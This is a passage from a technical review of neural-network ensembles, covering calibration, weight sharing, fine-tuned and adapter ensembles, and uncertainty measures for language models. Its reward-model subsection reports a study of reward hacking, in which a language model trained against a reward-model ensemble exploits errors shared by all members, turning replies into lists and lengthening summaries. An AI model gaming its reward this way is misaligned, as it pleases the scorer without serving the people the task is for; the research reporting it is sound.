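The deep ensemble had a higher calibration error than the single network. Lafage and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation. Averaging is another likely cause, since the single network was already well calibrated and averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident. Their ImageNet results fit this explanation. Combining three vision transformers raised the calibration error from 0.01 to 0.03, and temperature scaling brought it back to 0.01. The ensemble improved accuracy from 80.7% to 82.2% and negative log-likelihood from 0.71 to 0.65. MIMO performed about as well as one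 transformer, with 80.6% accuracy and a negative log-likelihood of 0.72, though its confidence scores separated correct predictions from errors slightly better.

Sharing methods have several settings that affect their results, and these benchmarks used particular choices of them. Lafage and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the members of their Packed-Ensembles were too small. Making them wider would probably help, but it would also use up the memory the method is meant to save.

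### One larger network

If small members are the problem, a developer might put all the weights into one network. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argued for this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022). They found that a single, larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble also matched the ensemble's uncertainty estimates, in addition to the similar scores on shifted data described in the previous section.

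They also examined where ensembles help. An ensemble outperformed a single small network on the inputs where its members disagreed most, but a single larger network improved on the small one for largely the same inputs. Disagreement between small networks may therefore indicate which inputs need a better model, whether an ensemble or a larger network, rather than explain the ensemble's gains.

Because this comparison holds accuracy fixed, it shows that a larger network with the same accuracy is probably an adequate replacement for an ensemble, but not whether such a network exists for the task or takes less computing to train. A single network also provides no disagreement term, so anyone who needs to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty needs another method.

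In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2025), Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss provide a theory for the comparison at a fixed number of weights. They study random feature models, which resemble networks in which only the last layer is trained and the hidden layers keep their random initial weights. These models are overparameterised, meaning they have more features than training examples and can fit the training data exactly.

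The main idea takes only a few lines. Let $\phi_d$ be the list of values that feature $d$ takes on the training inputs, and $\phi_d(x)$ its value on a new input $x$. One can split the new value into a part that the training values predict and a remainder $r_d$:

$$\phi_d(x) = a^{\top}\phi_d + r_d$$

The numbers in $a$ are the same for every feature. A member combines its features with weights $c_d$ that reproduce the training labels $y$ exactly, so $\sum_d c_d\phi_d = y$. Its prediction for the new input is therefore

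$$f(x) = \sum_d c_d\,\phi_d(x) = a^{\top}y + \sum_d c_d\, r_d$$

The first term, $a^{\top}y$, is the same for all members and equals the prediction of one infinitely wide model. The second term differs between members and, under suitable assumptions about the features, averages to zero. An infinite ensemble therefore makes the same prediction as that model. Dern and colleagues also show that finite ensembles quickly approach single models with the same total number of weights.

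In the formula, ensemble members differ only through the remainders, which shrink as a model gets wider. Disagreement between members therefore measures how much the prediction would change with more features, not the uncertainty that remains given the training data.

How far this applies to real networks is debatable. The result is exact only without a penalty on large weights, and holds approximately when the penalty is small. More importantly, random feature models don't learn their features, whereas in Allen-Zhu and Li's account, ensembles of real networks work because different members learn different features. Their experiment supports this distinction, since ten networks trained separately clearly beat the same ten trained jointly as one large model.

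Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues also found an advantage for real ensembles in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles* (2020). With the total number of weights fixed, one large network could have a worse calibrated log-likelihood than an ensemble of several medium-sized ones. Dividing the weights doesn't always help, though. In the driving benchmark, Packed-Ensembles performed similarly to the single network with about as many weights, a quarter of the deep ensemble's total.

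The disagreement is partly about what each comparison holds fixed:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abe and colleagues, ensembles and larger networks | Accuracy | Similar uncertainty and robustness |
| Dern and colleagues, random feature models | Total weights | Nearly the same predictions |
| Lobacheva and colleagues, image networks | Total weights | Several medium networks can win |
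| Allen-Zhu and Li, ten networks trained separately or jointly | Total weights and architecture | Separate training wins |
| Lafage and colleagues, Packed-Ensembles and one network | Total weights, roughly | Similar scores |
| Sommer and colleagues, sampling and deep ensembles | Starting networks, but not computing time | Sampling wins |

Comparisons at equal accuracy show that ensembles have no kind of uncertainty that single networks lack, but not that a larger network is the most efficient way to reach that accuracy. Allen-Zhu and Li's result doesn't settle whether it is, because jointly training ten small networks is a poor substitute for training a well-designed large one.

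### What each budget favours

Weight sharing is a poor choice when training time is the main limit. In the 2026 study, BatchEnsemble took 61 minutes, only 14 fewer than the deep ensemble. If there is time for only one run, a single good network or one of the one-run methods described earlier works better. If there is time for several, one test is to train a network at the current size and another at about twice the width, which has roughly four times the weights. Increasing the size is the better choice if the larger network clearly beats an ensemble of four small ones, while training independent networks is better if the extra width barely improves results. Langevin sampling is worth considering for small networks on tabular data, where it added little time and the reported gains were largest.

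At four bytes per weight, one ResNet-18 takes 45 megabytes of storage and an ensemble of four takes 179. A single network with four times the weights takes the same storage but needs more working memory, because all its weights must be loaded at once, while the ensemble's members can be loaded in turn. Sampling needs the most storage, since ten chains with 100 saved samples each would take 45 gigabytes for the same architecture. If there is room for only one network, BatchEnsemble and Masksembles fit, but they improved results little or not at all in the benchmarks above, so one calibrated network is the safer default.

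Methods that average many samples, including HMC, Langevin ensembles and Multi-SWAG, are too slow where predictions have to be fast. A larger network is also slower, since four times the weights means roughly four times the computation per image. MIMO needs only one pass, but so far it has only matched a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg rate another single-pass method, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, more highly. It keeps unfamiliar inputs far from the training data in the network's internal representation and lowers its confidence there. They credit it with calibration and out-of-domain detection close to those of a deep ensemble, though it represents only one solution. It is a sensible candidate for fast systems that must detect unfamiliar inputs. For ordinary in-domain probabilities, a single network with a fitted temperature is the baseline to improve on.

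## Ensembles that share one pretrained network

The methods compared so far mostly train their members from random weights, but developers of large models rarely do this. Instead, they take a network pretrained at length on a huge general dataset and fine-tune it, training it briefly on their own task. Pretraining five networks would cost too much, so an ensemble usually consists of several fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network.

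Like snapshots, these copies share most of their training. In one experiment in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023), pretraining took 1,000 epochs on ImageNet and fine-tuning took 25 epochs on CIFAR-100, a much smaller dataset, so fine-tuning made up only about a thousandth of the images that each network processed. Image networks trained from scratch can end up in the same basin even if they separate after the first few percent of training, so one might expect copies that separate this late to be almost identical.

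In practice the copies differ more than that, because fine-tuning trains them on a new task with new labels, and the last layer usually starts from new random weights. A pretrained network may already detect both wheels and headlights, and one copy can learn to rely on wheels while another relies on headlights. But if pretraining never produced a headlight detector, all the copies start without one, and a small fine-tuning set may not be enough for them to learn it.

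The comparison with snapshots also fails because a fine-tuned network that moves far from its pretrained weights can lose general knowledge that its small dataset can't replace. When a network is trained from scratch, more training on the same data can undo the effects of a high learning rate.

### Staying near the pretrained weights or leaving them

Sadrtdinov and colleagues took five ResNet-50 networks that Ashukha and colleagues had pretrained with labels, and pretrained another five themselves without labels. They fine-tuned all ten on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN-397, a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. They compared ensembles fine-tuned from one pretrained network with ensembles whose members were each pretrained separately. They also built snapshot ensembles by fine-tuning a network in the ordinary way and then restarting the learning rate.

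These are the results for five members on CIFAR-100 after pretraining without labels. The disagreement is divided by the higher of the two members' error rates:

| | Average member | Normalised disagreement | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one pretrained network | 85.96% | 0.66 | 87.33% |
| Snapshots that stay in the basin | 85.27% | 0.72 | 87.11% |
| Snapshots that leave the basin | 82.52% | 0.81 | 85.60% |
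| StarSSE | 85.79% | 0.72 | 87.63% |
| Separately pretrained networks | 85.96% | 0.80 | 88.10% |

Averaging copies of one pretrained network gave 64% of the gain from averaging separately pretrained networks (1.4 points compared with 2.1). When the networks were pretrained on labels, it gave 50%.

The snapshots that left the basin disagreed as much as separately pretrained networks, but their ensemble was less accurate than one ordinary fine-tuned network. Each snapshot's test accuracy was lower than the last, while training accuracy rose or stayed at its maximum. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conclude that the snapshots overfitted the new task and lost the benefit of pretraining. Their high disagreement was a bad sign because it came partly from the lower accuracy of individual snapshots.

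StarSSE, a modified snapshot method, prevents each new member from drifting further from the pretrained weights than the last. It fine-tunes one network normally, then starts every other member from that network's weights and trains each for one cycle at a raised learning rate. StarSSE beat ordinary copies in five of the six combinations of dataset and pretraining, closing between 39% and 81% of the gap between those copies and separately pretrained networks. It was slightly worse than the copies in the sixth, CIFAR-10 with labelled pretraining.

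Tuning may explain part of this lead. The ordinary copies used the settings that gave the best single network, while StarSSE used those that gave the best ensemble of five. Varying the learning rate, weight decay and training length among the ordinary copies raised their ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 87.60%, practically the same as StarSSE's. With varied image alterations, StarSSE reached 87.82%, below the 88.10% of separately pretrained networks.

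On corrupted images, StarSSE ensembles were less accurate than ordinary copies because their individual members had lost more accuracy. The experiments measured accuracy and disagreement, so they don't show which method gives better probabilities.

### Reward models and errors that all members share

A reward model is a network that scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on pairs of responses for which people have marked the better one. If the two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$ have rewards $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the predicted probability that people prefer the second is

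$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}$$

A lead of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%. Developers use the rewards to pick the best of several responses, or to train a language model to produce responses with high rewards. Both uses favour responses whose rewards are mistakenly high, a problem known as reward hacking. An ensemble should help if its members make different mistakes.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how different the ensemble members need to be. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, and fine-tuned each one five times per task, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. The pretraining seed also determined which part of the text collection a network was trained on, so separately pretrained networks differed in data as well as initial weights.

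The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. At the largest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed much more when choosing the best of 64 summaries. Two models with the same pretraining picked the same summary 43% of the time, compared with 26% for two models with different pretraining.

Models with the same pretraining also had more overestimates in common. When one model chose the best of 64, the average reward rose by 2.21 as scored by that model, by 1.96 as scored by other models with the same pretraining, and by 1.68 as scored by models with different pretraining.

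Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the rewards of five models. The table shows how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen response to one from the original language model:

| | Summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. With a separate language model, PaLM 2, as the judge, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also did better on summaries, but the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on replies.

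Even separately pretrained members shared errors. When the researchers trained a language model against such an ensemble, it learned patterns that every member scored highly. About half of its replies became lists, compared with 8% of the responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers.

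Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' rewards from their average penalises responses the members disagree about, but not errors they share. When choosing the best of 64 summaries, this method gave 89.5%, slightly below using the average alone.

### Ensembles of low-rank adapters

Storing several fine-tuned copies of a large language model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction:

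$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a rank of 8, the two matrices together contain 65,536 numbers, which is 0.4% as many as $W$. Developers can also train many adapters together. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, a training step for 32 adapters took 8% longer than a step for one.

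Adapters that share one network are less diverse than full copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues took small language models that had completed 62.5% of their training and continued training either all the weights or only adapters. The spread between two adapters was a half to a quarter of the spread between two full copies. The formula in the earlier section on uncertainty implies that full copies that separate this late keep about 30% of the spread of independent runs, so adapters would keep roughly 8–15%. However, these models continued training on the same kind of text, and adapters that learn a new task may differ more.

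*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports a much better result for image and other classifiers. Its adapter ensembles beat ensembles of fully fine-tuned networks on many tasks, in both accuracy and calibration. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the fully fine-tuned networks also shared their pretraining. The comparison therefore does not show that adapters can replace separate pretraining, only that they can replace full fine-tuning.

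Developers have tried to make adapters differ more. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains five adapters that vary in rank, learning rate, adapted layers, seed and sample of the data. These adapters represent several reasonable ways to fine-tune, but varying these settings may not add much variety. Among 261 adapted models in the brain-encoding study, changing the seed, rank, layers or data subset added little useful diversity, while changing the architecture added more. The more diverse models tended to be weaker.

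*POETS* (2026) gives the adapters a different learning rate from the shared network. In its best configuration, the divergence between members nearly reached its maximum after 5% of training and then slowly fell. This suits the method's purpose of trying varied solutions before settling on one, but it means the final members may be alike.

According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), pretrained language models are reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning on a specific domain often makes them overconfident. Using an adapter doesn't reliably prevent this. *HypeLoRA* (2026) compared single adapters with full fine-tuning of RoBERTa, a language model for classifying text. Adapters had lower calibration error than full fine-tuning on two tasks and higher calibration error on two others, and better accuracy did not consistently come with better calibration.

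*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) includes results for C-LoRA, one of several methods that estimate uncertainty through adapters. These are its scores for an 8-billion-weight Llama model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

| Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 86.9% | 6.5% |
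| ARC, easier questions | 85.5% | 5.6% |
| ARC, harder questions | 81.6% | 7.1% |
| Chemistry | 45.6% | 26.5% |
| Physics | 40.4% | 30.3% |

Calibration remained good when the questions changed slightly but got worse when they changed a lot. A developer who wants to justify an adapter ensemble for in-domain use should first compare it with a single adapter at its best temperature.

### Independently pretrained language models

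Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked what to do when computing is plentiful but text is scarce. They trained language models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and averaged the members' logits. Their loss is the negative log-likelihood per token. By fitting curves to the measured losses, they estimated the lowest loss each approach could reach:

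| | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One network of unlimited size | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of networks with 300 million weights | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size | 3.17 |

These limits are extrapolations, but an ensemble of three trained networks, each with 300 million weights, had a lower loss than the limit estimated for a single network of unlimited size. Kim and colleagues then trained one small network on a mix of real text and text generated by an ensemble of eight. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best ordinary network of its size (the losses were 3.36 for the small network, 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the ordinary network).

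Large ensembles did better when each member trained for twice as many epochs with half the weight decay, although such a member had a loss of 3.71 on its own, worse than the best single network. Varying only the initial weights or only the order of the training text gave most of the benefit of varying both, and the order mattered slightly more. In Fort and colleagues' image networks, the initial weights mattered more.

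Ensembles also helped when the members shared their pretraining. Kim and colleagues continued training copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks was 35.8% with one copy, 38.8% with two, 40.4% with four and 40.6% with eight. They had no separately pretrained Llama models to compare with, so these figures don't show how much shared pretraining reduced the gain from ensembling.

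Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found less advantage in ensembling in 2026. At equal total weights and equal data, most of their ensembles of two or three language models had a higher loss than one larger model. For the Pythia family, they estimate that pairs would overtake single models only at 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion weights per member. The two studies' results probably differ because Kim and colleagues trained their networks on so little text that a larger one could improve only slightly, whereas Pythia models train on 300 billion tokens. On specialised material such as chess games and chemical formulas, many of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' ensembles did beat single models.

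### Lower loss and better uncertainty estimates

A lower loss can come entirely from better predictions, so it doesn't show whether disagreement identifies the places where a model is wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this separately. They treated a stronger language model's probabilities as the truth and measured how far the ensemble members were from them at each point in a text. Then they tried to predict that error, either from the spread between members or from the entropy of a single member. The table gives the share of variation that each explained for the largest models in four families:

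| | Spread between members | Entropy of one member |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| DataDecide | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Qwen | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Delphi | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Entropy also rises where the next word is unpredictable for any model, which may be why it predicts the error less well. But the stronger model also makes errors, and the Qwen ensemble pairs models from two generations instead of two seeds. In the small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained themselves, entropy predicted the error better than spread did.

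Recalibration barely helped in this setting, lowering the loss by less than 0.34% across 45 pretrained models. Ensembles therefore improve the uncertainty estimates of pretrained language models mainly by identifying where those models lack knowledge. For fine-tuned models, they may also correct overconfidence.

### Scores and tests for generated text

The log-likelihood can also be used for language models if all members predict each next token of the same existing text. Comparing their probabilities token by token requires a shared vocabulary. Losses from models with different vocabularies are comparable only per character or byte. A bootstrap should resample whole documents or long passages, because neighbouring tokens are not independent.

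The straight-line test also works for networks that start from one pretrained model. Kim and colleagues averaged the weights of their continued Llama models, and the averaged model did slightly better than the ensemble. Averaging the weights of separately pretrained networks brought accuracy close to random guessing. The Llama models evidently shared a basin but still differed enough for an ensemble to help.

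Disagreement has to be defined differently when the output is free text. If five adapters are asked for the capital of France, they might answer "Paris", "It's Paris", "Paris, France", "The answer is Paris" and "Lyon". Compared as strings, these are five different answers, with an entropy of 1.61 nats. Grouped by meaning, they are four votes against one, with an entropy of 0.50 nats, which is called the semantic entropy. Its quality depends on the method used to decide which answers mean the same thing.

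Five random samples from one model show how uncertain that model is, but not whether another model would answer differently. To isolate differences between ensemble members, *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) takes one answer from each of five adapters, always choosing the most probable next token. This removes the randomness of sampling but also hides how close each adapter was to a different answer.

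The Jensen–Shannon divergence works at each token, but averaging it over a long text can hide disagreement at a few tokens. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) notes that most positions in generated code are brackets, indentation and keywords, on which adapters trivially agree. If the divergence is 0.2 nats at five tokens out of 100 and zero elsewhere, the average is 0.01 nats. It is better to report the highest values as well, or to compare only the tokens that determine the answer.

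Calibration error and the Brier score work unchanged for multiple-choice questions. For free text, a developer needs a judgement of whether the whole answer is right and a single confidence for that answer. The product of the token probabilities is a poor choice for this confidence because an answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of only 0.12, even if every likely alternative is a correct paraphrase.

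Reward models need another adjustment. Adding a constant, such as 10, to all of a model's rewards for one prompt doesn't change which response it prefers, but it makes the model appear to disagree with the others. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by adding a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero. Comparing the models' reward differences or response rankings also avoids the problem.

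The deep ensemble equivalent is the hardest score to apply to ensembles that share one pretrained network, because its reference is a series of independently pretrained networks. If the reference networks are instead copies of one pretrained model, an adapter ensemble may match five of them and still perform much worse than five separately pretrained networks. A paper that reports the score for fine-tuned models should state which reference it used.
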